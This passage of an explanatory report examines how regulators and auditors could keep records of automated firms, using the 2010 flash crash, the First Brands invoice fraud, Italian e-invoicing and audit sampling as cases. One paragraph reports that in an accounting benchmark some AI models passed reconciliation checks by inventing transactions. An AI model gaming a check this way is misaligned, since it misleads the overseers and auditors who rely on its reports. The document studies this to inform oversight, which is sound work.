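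Large investors usually leave such sales to software that splits them into small orders. The CFTC told Congress that month that an investor could choose the software from a drop-down menu with a few clicks. In this sale, the program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale finished in about 20 minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) notes that an earlier large sale had taken more than five hours.

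Under that rule, the program sells more when volume rises, even if no new buyers want to keep the contracts. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 in a minute, the first program sells 4,500 in the next.

At 2:45, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 futures contracts in about 15 seconds and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices fell another 1.7 percent in those seconds, while outstanding orders to buy the futures shrank to $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day.

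At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then rebounded. Individual shares took longer to recover. Many trading firms' systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far, so some shares had almost no genuine buyers left. A few traded at one cent because the only remaining offers to buy were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348, and exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

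### Five months to reconstruct an afternoon

SEC and CFTC staff published a first report 12 days after the crash, according to Schapiro and Gensler (2010) in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*. The report contained six working hypotheses. Staff had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism but could not completely rule them out. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final report to 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

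The futures trades were easier to trace because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, CME in Chicago, which held the complete list of orders. About 250 firms processed trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 p.m., and CFTC staff began with the ten largest positions on each side of the market. The big seller already appears in the first report, but is not named.

Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own records. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) quotes the SEC as saying that staff had analysed over 19 billion traded shares, and the best prices on each exchange for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that trading took place in microseconds, but the process of collecting data about it was "neither standardized nor fully automated".

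Two main kinds of record existed. Brokers could supply details of completed trades on request, including customers' names, but not of changed or cancelled orders. A separate system tracked orders, but in 2010 it did not yet cover all listed shares. Staff had to convert these sources to a common format and match them. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes this process as cumbersome, slow and prone to error. Staff also interviewed traders, and better data would not have made the interviews much quicker.

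In June 2010, before the agencies had fully explained the crash, the SEC approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares whose price moved too fast. Like the five-second pause in Chicago, these pauses work without anyone knowing why the price is moving. A regulator of automated firms could set similar limits, for instance on how much a firm may borrow in a day, without understanding every decision behind the borrowing.

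### Competing explanations

The final report concluded that a large automated sale in a nervous market had set off the crash, and that other programs' reactions had made it worse. Chilton said in summary that there was "no one culprit". Others had already proposed different causes, including currency movements and a hedge fund's large purchase of options that pay out when shares fall. The data company Nanex suspected that some traders had tried to slow down their competitors by flooding exchanges with orders.

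An obvious problem with the agencies' explanation is that the seller accounted for only about 9 percent of trading while its program was running. The seller had also sold fewer than half of its contracts when the futures hit their low, and it sold the rest while prices were recovering.

In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-mini market on many days, including the day of the crash. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao's program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them away whenever the price came close, so hardly any were filled. According to the charges, these orders at times made up at least a fifth of all sell orders visible on the exchange on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing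 and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

The guilty plea established that Sarao had broken the law, but not that he had caused the crash. He had switched his program off by about 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall. In 2017 Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded from detailed order data that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the agencies' original account was more consistent with the evidence. Economists who examined high-frequency trading that day found that the traders had behaved much as they had on the three previous days. The traders apparently made the fall worse by competing with the big seller for the few remaining buyers, but they did not start it.

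Sarao's case suggests that a complete record of orders is not enough to detect manipulation. CME had every order he placed, and the agencies used its order data for their first report, but neither of their reports identified him. The investigators were not looking for spoofing in 2010. The CFTC began to investigate him after an independent trader replaying old market data noticed the pattern and reported it.

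### How the audit trail follows an order

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, and adopted it as Rule 613 in July 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, to design and run the system together. According to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), the agency approved their plan in November 2016, and they replaced the first contractor with FINRA in February 2019. Brokers began reporting in phases from 2020. The exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the system was fully operational on 15 July 2024, twelve years after the rule was adopted. An industry that doubled every year, as in Binder's model, would have doubled twelve times in that time.

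The system holds a separate record for each time someone creates, changes, cancels or executes an order, and each time a broker passes it on or another firm receives it. Each record gives the security, the price, the quantity and the time to the millisecond or finer, with codes for the firm and the customer.

Suppose a pension fund asks broker A to sell 1,000 shares. Broker A gives the order its own number and sends it to broker B with the label R5. Broker B reports that it received R5, then sends 600 shares to one exchange and 400 to another under two new labels. Each exchange reports the label it received and what happened to the shares. The central system joins any two records that share a label and gives the whole chain a single order number, so no broker or exchange needs to know the whole route. If broker B mistypes R5 in its report, the chain breaks there until someone corrects the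 error.

The table shows the system's fixed deadlines, in New York time, for an order placed on a Monday in a week without holidays.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges report the day's events |
| Tuesday, noon | The operator tells them about errors |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Regulators can search the raw records |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges send corrections |
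| Following Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Regulators can search the corrected and linked records |

The audit trail is far quicker than any company accounts. Even a firm that doubled in size every month would be only about 1.2 times its recorded size after eight days. But the 2010 crash was over in half an hour, so the audit trail could help regulators investigate a similar crash but not stop it.

The system took in 154 trillion records in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day. That is more than ten times the 58 billion a day projected in the 2016 plan, and well above the often-cited 500 billion. Options account for much of the growth. SEC staff calculated that the number of options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

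### Costs, privacy and control

The volume explains most of the cost. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run.

| Estimate or budget | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| 2016 estimate | 55.8 |
| 2025 budget, as first approved | 248 |
| 2025 budget, revised in May | 228 |
| 2025 budget, revised in November | 188 |
| 2026 budget | 156 |

The system became expensive because automated trading produced over ten times as many records as the plan had assumed. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in 2025 that costs had "ballooned beyond belief", but the cost per million records fell from about $3.80 in the 2016 estimate to about $1.60, based on the original 2025 budget and the 2024 volume. Anyone who budgets for a similar log of automated firms' decisions could easily underestimate the number of records too.

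Some of the savings since then have come from making the data less convenient to use. The operator moves some data to cheaper storage after 15 days, has longer to link records, and does less work on those that arrive late. Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* describes further changes, proposed in December 2025, that could save $55 million to $73 million a year. The SEC approved similar amendments in early 2026, including a cap on spending.

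Exchanges, FINRA and brokers have disagreed over who should pay for the system. Each exchange has a vote on the committee that runs it, and FINRA complained that four companies that own multiple exchanges controlled 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers pay much of the bill but have no vote. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding order in a ruling about fees that let exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers (PolicyRisk, 2025). The SEC approved a new arrangement in March 2026, and within days the American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, went back to court to challenge it.

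Privacy was the other main objection. The original plan included investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The association's president called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", open to hackers and warrantless government surveillance. The SEC dropped social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020, and names and addresses of American investors in February 2025. In January 2026 it removed the remaining customer details and let the operator delete those already collected. A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the system.

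Each customer has a code, so regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers, though they have to ask a broker who the customer is. This is a reasonable compromise for individual investors, but it would slow an inquiry into an automated firm that traded through forty subsidiaries. Each subsidiary would presumably have its own code, so the firm would look like forty unrelated customers until regulators requested the names.

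In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether to redesign or replace the system. Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, reports that the SEC received hundreds of comments, and that in August Atkins announced a plan to rescind the 2012 rule. The formal proposal followed on 20 November. Exchanges and brokers would report nearly the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or a contractor it chose, and Congress would fund the system. The plan would save more than $100 million a year, according to Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*.

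Much of the industry likes the idea. SIFMA, which represents large brokers and banks, complained in *The CAT's Out of Sync* about unclear costs and the protection of sensitive data, and now supports direct SEC control (SIFMA, 2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists FINRA, Citadel and several exchanges among those that had asked for public funding. Comments are open until 25 January 2027.

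So the record would continue if the rule were rescinded, but it would depend on the federal budget. The statistical agencies' recent staff losses and cancelled releases show the risk of relying on federal funding. On the other hand, the present system's fees have been disputed in court for years, and an agency that both pays for the data and uses it has a better reason to decide which parts are worth keeping.

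### Recording and explaining

The audit trail shows that a regulator can record automated activity in great detail, and SEC staff use it in investigations. In December 2022 the agency charged a trader at a large asset manager and an outside associate with making at least $47 million by trading just ahead of the manager's big orders, and said that staff had used the audit trail to uncover the scheme. Linked records help in such cases because they show one customer repeatedly trading shortly before another. Investigators still need other evidence, such as messages, to prove that one person tipped off the other.

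Several conditions made the record possible. There are fewer than 30 exchanges and associations to coordinate. An order is a standard object with a price, a quantity and a security, so software can compare millions of them. The law requires both the firm that sends an order and the firm that receives it to report it, so that the two reports can be checked against each other. Even under these conditions, firms submit data in a range of formats, and the operator has to use computing power to convert them.

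An automated firm's other activities are much less uniform than trading. A contract to build a warehouse may run to hundreds of pages, and a decision to close a product line may leave no document that an outsider would recognise. Trading programs are also simpler than the AI systems that would run such a firm. A person at the investment firm in 2010 chose the 9 percent rule and could explain it in a sentence.

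The crash also shows that a record of actions is of little use for establishing causes. To decide whether the big sale caused the crash, investigators need to know what other traders would have done without it. They can't find out by deleting the sale from the data and replaying the afternoon, because the other programs' orders were partly reactions to the sale. The audit trail contains orders, but not the instructions owners gave their programs. It also doesn't cover futures, so investigators of a similar crash would still have to combine it with records from Chicago.

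The November proposal would let most firms' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. A fast program can send and cancel many orders in that time, so two brokers' reported times may not show whose program reacted to the other's. If both brokers' orders reach the same exchange, its clock can show which came first.

Automated firms might be easier to investigate than human traders in one respect, because an investigator could rerun an AI system's decision but not a person's. The investigator could give a saved copy of the system the same information, change one item and see whether the decision changes. The firm would have to keep the exact version of the system and everything it had received, which the audit trail rules do not require of anyone. Testing one system also would not show how its competitors would have responded.

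Most companies do not trade shares, so a regulator who wanted a similar record of their business would need another standard document that both sides of a transaction already produce. The nearest equivalent is probably the invoice, which some tax authorities now collect electronically.

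## Supply chains seen through invoices: First Brands and electronic invoicing

An invoice records the seller, the buyer, what was sold, the price and the date. Both sides normally keep a copy, so an outsider can compare the copies. The failure of First Brands, an American car-parts group, shows what can happen when lenders see only the seller's version. In Italy, by contrast, almost every invoice between businesses passes through a government computer system before it reaches the buyer.

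### How companies borrow against invoices

A parts maker that delivers $100,000 of brake pads to a retailer in June may have to wait until September for the money. To get cash sooner, it can sell the invoice to a finance company called a factor. The factor might pay $95,000 straight away and collect the full $100,000 when the retailer pays. The parts maker could instead borrow against the invoice, but it would still owe the lender if the retailer never paid.

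Trade Treasury Payments explains that accountants treat an invoice financing deal as a sale when the risks pass to the financier, but may treat it as borrowing if the seller keeps a significant share of them. A sale adds no debt to the seller's balance sheet, so a company can raise a lot of money this way without appearing to borrow more.

First Brands used two kinds of factoring, according to Truck Parts & Service's *Court filings detail alleged wrongdoing in First Brands' collapse* (2026). In customer-linked factoring, the customer checked and approved the invoice, a bank working with the customer paid First Brands, and the customer later paid the bank. In third-party factoring, a factor unconnected to the customer bought the invoice, and nobody verified it. First Brands collected the customer's payment and had to pass it on to the factor. First Brands also used supply-chain finance, in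 which a financier pays a company's suppliers and the company repays the financier later.

### What First Brands owed

Patrick James founded First Brands in 2013 and expanded it by buying other companies, including the maker of FRAM filters. The company reported annual sales of about $5 billion but had $12 million in cash when it filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025. The table shows its obligations as the first court documents described them, according to *First Brands After Conversion* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

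| Type of financing | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Debt on the balance sheet | 6.1 |
| Debt of special-purpose companies | 2.3 |
| Factoring | 2.3 |
| Supply-chain finance | 0.8 |

Nelson Mullins warns against adding these amounts together, because the documents did not define the categories consistently and no single statement reconciled them. SFNet's *Lender Clash Over First Brands Collateral Spotlights Off-Balance Sheet Risks* (2025) points out that hidden financing on this scale is rare for a large borrower. The law firm Willkie (2026) partly blames private lenders who provided money quickly after limited checks.

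The company's advisers could not immediately work out what had happened. Raistone, one of the factors, said that First Brands had collected about $1.9 billion from customers on invoices it had already sold and had not passed the money on. Octus reports that First Brands' lawyers answered "We don't know" when Raistone asked whether the company had received that sum.

### Charges, guilty pleas and findings

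In January 2026 federal prosecutors charged Patrick James and his brother Edward, a former senior executive, with fraud. *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) alleges that from at least 2018 First Brands invented some invoices, inflated others and sold some more than once. In one example from the indictment, the company billed a customer $8,976.24 for parts in June 2025. It allegedly sold that invoice to one factor as a debt of $17,826.26 and three days later to another as a debt of $463,734.92. Prosecutors say factors held $2.7 billion of fake customer debts by the time of the bankruptcy.

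Prosecutors also allege that companies Patrick James owned borrowed money to buy First Brands' inventory, then pledged the inventory to their lenders even though First Brands' main lenders already had a claim on it. They say the money reached First Brands through other companies so that it looked like ordinary customer payments.

Both brothers have pleaded not guilty. Their trial was due to start in July 2026, but by June it was expected in February 2027, according to Truck Parts & Service's *Former First Brands execs released from home confinement* (2026). By then, prosecutors had given the defence more than 4.4 million documents, mostly from over 133 outside organisations.

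Two other executives have admitted fraud. Stephen Graham, the former chief financial officer, pleaded guilty to four counts covering 2018 to 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *First Brands Ex-CFO Pleads Guilty, Turns on James Brothers* (2026). Peter Brumbergs, a former senior vice president of finance, also pleaded guilty. Their pleas establish that there was a fraud, but no jury has yet decided whether the brothers directed it.

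Martin De Luca, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in April 2026 that he had found evidence of "widespread fraud" against the third-party factors. He also identified 36 transfers totaling $720 million to Patrick James or companies James controlled. Truck Parts & Service's *Court-appointed examiner reveals findings in First Brands bankruptcy* notes that De Luca called the report interim because he had spent his $7 million budget and still had significant work left. The judge refused to increase the budget. James replied that the transfers appeared in the company's ledger and that De Luca had ignored about $600 million that flowed back.

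The bankruptcy has not settled these disputes either. On 24 August 2026 Judge Christopher Lopez rejected a plan to repay creditors with money from lawsuits against insiders and others (Knauth, 2026, *Judge rejects First Brands' plan to pay down debts by pursuing lawsuits*). On 1 September he converted the case to Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells the remaining assets and takes over the company's legal claims. Nelson Mullins stresses that Lopez did not decide the criminal charges or those claims. They include a $2.9 billion suit against Onset, a lender that says it was a victim of the fraud.

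### What lenders and auditors saw

Several lenders came close to discovering the false invoices. In about 2023, prosecutors say, a junior employee answered a factor's query by sending it the real invoices. The factor's audit partner asked about "huge" discrepancies between these invoices and the information it had received earlier. Patrick James then allegedly had emails from that factor and others restricted to a single executive. In July 2025, another lender asked about a certain kind of off-balance-sheet financing, and an executive replied that First Brands had none. Prosecutors say it had $2 billion.

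Some investors had already decided to avoid First Brands. The investment firm Silver Point Capital had followed the company, noticed warning signs and held none of its debt after January 2022. Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Blindsides Wall Street in 'Black Box' Loan Fiasco* (2025) reports that James's brother reacted angrily when investors asked to see invoices. Few outsiders knew about all the warnings, so each could treat the ones it saw as isolated problems.

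Lenders in Europe had better information. Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes "critical" to First Brands alleged fraud* describes what company executives told the examiner. European banks often connected their software directly to a borrower's accounts. The European teams of Citi and BBVA turned First Brands down after becoming concerned about its information. In North America, employees prepared spreadsheets by hand and uploaded them to a financing platform. Lenders there typically did not see the invoices or check the figures against the company's database. Because customers paid First Brands rather than the factors, the company could also repay an old deal with money from a new one.

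Funds that bought about $70 million of First Brands' debt are suing its auditor, BDO, saying it missed obvious warnings. Accounting Today's *First Brands creditor sues auditor BDO over missed red flags* reports that a former executive told the examiner the company had chosen BDO because it seemed less rigorous. Witnesses also said BDO did not look directly into the company's accounting system. BDO denies wrongdoing and says executives set out to deceive it. It also objects that the examiner never interviewed its staff or reviewed its files, and the examiner said he needed to do more work before judging the audits.

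Outdated information was a minor part of the problem at First Brands. The admitted fraud lasted about seven years, and the factors that bought the company's invoices received details of new ones with each purchase. Daily spreadsheets would have contained the same false numbers, but a few calls to First Brands' customers could have exposed them.

### One invoice, two loans

A lender can keep perfect records and still lose money. Suppose a supplier has three genuine unpaid invoices worth $200,000. Two lenders each advance 90 percent of the value of any invoice they accept, and neither can see the other's ledger.

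| Invoice | Customer owes | Lender A's ledger | Lender B's ledger | Shared register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | $100,000 | $100,000 | | Lender A |
| 102 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | Lender A; refuses B |
| 103 | $40,000 | | $40,000 | Lender B |
| **Total** | **$200,000** | **$160,000** | **$100,000** | **$200,000** |

Lender A advances $144,000 and Lender B advances $90,000, so the supplier receives $234,000 against invoices that will bring in only $200,000. When the customer pays invoice 102, the payment can repay only one lender. The supplier can repay the other by selling a new invoice, and neither lender will notice until the supplier runs out of new financing.

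With a shared register, Lender B would learn before paying out that invoice 102 already had a claim on it. But a dishonest supplier could change the number to 102B, or change the amount, and register it as a different invoice. The register therefore needs an original copy of each invoice that the supplier cannot edit. All lenders would also have to register their claims, since an unregistered claim would stay hidden.

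American states already keep public registers where lenders file their claims on business assets. The filings usually describe the assets in general terms, such as "all accounts receivable", and do not list individual invoices. Chile has something closer to the register in the example. Its tax authority holds electronic invoices and runs a register in which companies record transfers of invoices to factors.

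In December 2025, First Brands asked the court to approve a procedure for deciding which invoices it had really sold and which it still owned. Chapter11Cases' *First Brands Seeks Court Approval for Reconciliation Procedures* reports that confusion over ownership had frozen about $250 million in cash.

### Italy's invoice system

Since January 2019 Italian businesses have had to send their invoices through the tax authority's Sistema di Interscambio, or Exchange System. Each invoice goes through these steps:

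1. The seller's software writes the invoice as a structured file, with both companies' tax numbers, a description, the price and the value-added tax (VAT). The seller normally has 12 days from the sale to send it.
2. The system checks the format and the tax numbers, and looks for an earlier copy of the same invoice.
3. If the file fails, the system sends it back, and in law the seller has not issued an invoice. The seller then has five days to correct it.
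4. If the file passes, the system delivers it to the buyer. This usually takes minutes but can take up to five days.

Buyers have a reason to insist on a proper invoice. A business pays the state the VAT it charged its customers minus the VAT it paid its suppliers, and it needs the suppliers' invoices to claim that deduction.

Italy's electronic invoicing system began in 2014 with invoices to central government and now handles more than two billion invoices a year. The smallest traders, who pay a flat-rate tax, joined in stages until January 2024. Doctors' bills to patients are excluded for privacy reasons. Italy needed permission from the other EU governments to make electronic invoicing mandatory, because EU law at the time let buyers refuse electronic invoices.

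The tax authority can therefore see most sales within 17 days. By then, even a firm that doubled every month would be only about 1.5 times its recorded size. Some sales take longer to appear because sellers who combine a month's deliveries into one invoice have until the 15th of the following month.

### The effect on unpaid VAT

The European Commission estimates each country's VAT gap, the difference between the VAT that businesses should pay and what the state collects. The table gives its estimates for Italy as first published.

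| Year | VAT gap, percent of VAT due | € billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.5 | 35.4 |
| 2019 | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| 2020 | 20.8 | 26.2 |
| 2021 | 10.8 | 14.6 |

The VAT gap fell by about 3 percentage points in the system's first year, but most of the improvement came in 2021. By then Italians were paying by card more often, and homeowners could claim generous tax credits for renovations if they had an invoice. The Commission also revises its estimates when the national accounts change. Italy's government attributed about €2 billion of extra VAT in 2019, a little over 1 percent of the VAT due that year, to electronic invoicing. The government had an interest in a favourable result because it wanted permission to continue, but the figure is modest enough to be plausible.

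A company can issue electronic invoices and still disappear before it pays its tax. Suppose a trader buys €1 million of earphones from another EU country without paying VAT, which is normal for sales between EU businesses. It resells them in Italy for €1 million plus €220,000 of VAT, keeps the tax and vanishes. The buyer still claims the €220,000 back from the state. In November 2024 the European Public Prosecutor's Office alleged that a network with links to the mafia had evaded €520 million through this type of fraud, using €1.3 billion of false invoices between 2020 and 2023, when electronic invoicing was compulsory in Italy.

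Other fraud relies on "ghost firms", which exist only to issue false invoices. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson, Pomeranz and colleagues, 2022) studied them using Ecuador's transaction-level tax data. About 5 percent of firms used such invoices each year, and false invoices made up 14 percent of those firms' recorded purchases. Ecuador recovered a substantial amount of tax by pursuing the ghosts' customers, who could be located and had assets. A system like Italy's also misses cash sales made without an invoice.

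### Reporting across EU borders

Italy's system covers only one country, but VAT fraud often relies on cross-border sales. In March 2025 EU governments adopted a package called VAT in the Digital Age. From July 2030, a business that sells to a business in another EU country will have to issue an electronic invoice, generally within ten days, and report the sale digitally. Buyers will generally have to report their purchases too, so that tax authorities can match the two reports. Sellers currently file summary lists of these sales, usually monthly or quarterly.

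The package also lets countries require electronic invoices for domestic transactions without EU permission. Countries that already had their own systems, such as Italy, have until 2035 to align them with the EU standard. The Commission expects the new reports to reduce VAT fraud by up to €11 billion a year, but they will start more than five years after governments agreed to them.

### Maps of who supplies whom

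Economists have used VAT records to map the supply chains of whole countries. Belgian firms must give the tax authority a yearly list of the business customers that bought more than €250 from them, with the total sold to each. In *Trade and Domestic Production Networks*, Dhyne, Kikkawa, Mogstad and colleagues (2021) combined these lists with customs records and found that most Belgian firms depended heavily on foreign goods, although only a small number imported much directly. The rest bought them through Belgian suppliers, so their dependence on imports would not show up in their own accounts.

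Such maps can also show which firms' failures would do the most damage. Diem, Borsos, Reisch and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, built one from the VAT records of about 92,000 Hungarian companies, then simulated each company's failure and traced the resulting shortages from customer to customer. The failure of any one of about 32 companies would have affected roughly 23 percent of national output. A company's size did not explain its importance, so a regulator that chose firms to watch by size, as American bank supervisors do, would miss some of them. The 23 percent estimate depends on assumptions about how easily customers could find another supplier.

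Such a map would be especially useful for tracking the companies in Critch's production web, which trade mainly with one another. A tax authority could see that a group of firms was buying less and less from outside, even if none of them had employees or published accounts. The Belgian lists arrive up to three months after the year they cover. Electronic invoices could cut the delay to weeks.

### Goods, purposes and owners

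An invoice is evidence that one company billed another, but it doesn't prove that anything was delivered, and a line such as "consulting services, October" doesn't show what the buyer wanted. Suppose three companies each bill the next one €1 million for consulting, with the third billing the first. Each owes €220,000 in VAT and deducts €220,000, so together they pay nothing. The tax authority holds three valid invoices for €3 million of sales, and a lender who checked them would find that the buyers had confirmed every one.

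Those invoices look far more suspicious if the same person owns all three companies, but an invoice names only the legal entities. Some governments therefore keep registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most small American companies to report theirs to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report in the first year. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, citing the burden on small businesses. Only foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report, and they can leave out American owners.

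The exemption matters more for automated firms than for most large companies. The original rules already excused an operating company with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, over $5 million in sales and an American office. Under those rules, an automated firm with five employees would have had to name its owners however much it sold, unless another exemption applied. The exemption removed that requirement in March 2025.

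Even the original register might not have helped the lenders who knew nothing of Patrick James's other companies, because it was closed to the public and banks could consult it only with the customer's consent. European registers are not fully open either, because the EU's top court ruled in 2022 that general public access violated owners' privacy. Registers also rely largely on what companies tell them, and an owner's name does not show whether a person or software makes the company's decisions.

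### Trade between automated firms

Sales between automated firms could be easier to follow than sales between ordinary ones. Their software could issue a structured invoice for every transaction at almost no cost, leaving both companies with a record of the sale. Volume should not be an obstacle, since the American system for recording share trading takes in hundreds of times as many entries in a day as Italy's invoicing system handles in a year. If a firm split into forty subsidiaries, it would start to produce invoices between them, which would show an investigator how they worked together.

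But a firm can also reorganise so that the invoices disappear. When a company buys its supplier and merges with it, sales between them become internal transfers that need no invoice. Italian companies under common control can get a similar result without merging if they register as a single VAT group. If the companies in a production web combined in this way, the tax authority would see only the group's purchases from outsiders and its sales to them.

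Automated firms would probably sell each other mostly software and services at first, and these are harder to check than brake pads. An inspector can count boxes in a warehouse, but would need the firms' own logs to confirm that one AI system had done a month's analysis for another. Circular billing would also take less work, because nobody would have to invent the documents by hand.

People who had worked at First Brands could explain its false invoices. Charles Moore, who took over as chief executive, testified in July 2026 that several former finance employees had acknowledged altering invoices, and he cited messages from 2022 about creating "dummy invoices" (Wells, 2026, *New First Brands CEO Details Alleged Fraud in Bankruptcy Court*). Prosecutors also plan to use text messages, secret recordings and insiders' testimony (Transport Topics, *Ex‑First Brands CFO Pleads Guilty in Fraud Case*).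 Investigators of an automated firm might have only the records its software saved.

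## Books kept by AI systems and the people who audit them

Auditors examine a company's records every year and get most of them from the company itself. At an automated firm, AI systems might write the accounts, the invoices behind them and the explanations of both, so auditors would have to rely more on evidence from banks, customers and suppliers.

### How auditors test the accounts

An auditor's opinion gives reasonable assurance that the financial statements as a whole contain no material error, meaning one large enough to affect the decisions of someone who relies on them. It does not guarantee that every entry is correct.

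A firm's financial statements come from its general ledger, the master record of its transactions. Suppose an oven manufacturer's ledger shows a $12,000 sale to a bakery on 28 December. An auditor who samples this entry asks for the order, the invoice and the delivery note. Auditors also trace delivery notes to the ledger, because a search that starts from the ledger cannot find a sale the firm never recorded.

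Auditors then reconcile the ledger, which means checking it against outside evidence such as bank statements. If the bakery has paid, the bank statement should show a $12,000 deposit. If it hasn't, the auditor can ask the bakery in writing whether it owes the money. Auditors also test the firm's controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors, such as a rule that nobody may both record and approve the same payment. If the controls work, the auditor can check fewer individual entries.

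| Step | Evidence from outside the firm | Evidence the firm's AI systems could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an entry against documents | Customer's order, signed delivery note | Sales invoice, internal memo |
| Tracing a document to the ledger | Haulier's list of deliveries | The firm's own dispatch records |
| Reconciliation | Statement sent directly by the bank | Bank data passed on by the firm |
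| Confirmation | Reply sent directly by the customer | The customer's contact details |
| Testing controls | The auditor's own trial transactions | Logs, approvals, written procedures |
| Asking questions | Answers from customers and suppliers | Explanations of entries |

Confirmation is usually the most reliable of these steps if the auditor finds the customer's address independently. American auditing standards now generally require auditors to confirm cash balances and unpaid customer bills with the other party, or to look at that party's records directly.

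Two internal records that agree are weaker evidence, especially if the same software wrote both. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a system whose AI agents prepare ledger entries, estimate costs not yet billed, and match invoices between companies in the same group. *AccountAgent* (2026) proposes an ordinary accounting safeguard, under which no single role can both record and approve a transaction. This stops one dishonest employee from doing both, but it would help less if one AI model filled both roles, because the model might approve its own mistake.

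### One hundred false entries in a million

Suppose an automated firm makes a million ledger entries a day, 100 of them are false, and an auditor examines 300 entries chosen at random. Let p be the share of entries that are false and n the size of the sample. Each pick misses the false entries with probability 1 − p, so

chance of picking at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.0001 and n = 300, the chance is about 3 percent.

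| False entries per million | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 300 entries can be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of all entries are false. At a firm that records a million entries a day, that still allows for almost 10,000 false ones daily. If only 100 of a day's entries were false, the auditor would need a sample of about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. At ten minutes per entry, checking that day's sample would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person.

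Growth makes false entries harder to catch by sampling if their number stays the same. When the firm made 10,000 entries a day, 100 false ones were 1 percent of the total, and a sample of 300 would have included at least one about 95 percent of the time. A firm that doubled every month would go from 10,000 entries a day to a million in less than seven months, and all of that growth could fall between two annual audits.

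Auditors can improve on a single random sample by sampling repeatedly or by value. If they took 300 entries every day for a month and the fraud continued at the same rate, they would have a 59 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. To sample by value, suppose the day's million entries total $100 million and the auditor counts through the dollars, examining the entry in which each 333,333rd dollar falls. A false entry of $400,000 is then certain to be in the sample. If the firm splits the same amount into 4,000 scattered entries of $100, the chance of picking at least one falls to about 70 percent.

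All these figures are chances of picking a false entry. An auditor who picks one may still accept it if the invoice behind it is false too. But 100 false entries of $100 each come to only $10,000 out of $100 million, which a financial auditor could reasonably treat as immaterial. A regulator looking for payments to a sanctioned company could not, because even one small payment might break the law.

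### AI systems as bookkeepers

Penrose, a New York company, published AccountingBench, the first well-known test of AI on a real company's books, in July 2025. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the test used a year of financial data from a software business with millions of dollars in revenue and compared each model's results with those of a qualified accountant. The models closed the books month by month, recording each month's transactions and reconciling the balances before moving on. The best stayed above 95 percent accurate for the first months, but errors then accumulated because each month began with the balances left by the one before.

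Penrose also found that some models passed reconciliation checks by inventing transactions or bringing in unrelated ones to make the totals match, so passing did not prove that a model had understood the books. An auditor who checked only that the ledger agreed with the bank balance would have missed this, but looking for each transaction on the bank statement would have exposed the invented ones.

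Models have improved a lot since then, and researchers have made the tests harder. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models eight attempts at each of 160 month-end tasks at ten simulated companies. The testing company Mercor built the test with Ramp, which sells financial software, and 42 accounting experts wrote the tasks. For each task, the model got a short request and had to find the relevant files itself, usually seven or eight. Another AI model then graded the answer against about 14 criteria.

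| Measure, July 2026 | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of criteria met | 56.4% | Claude Fable 5 |
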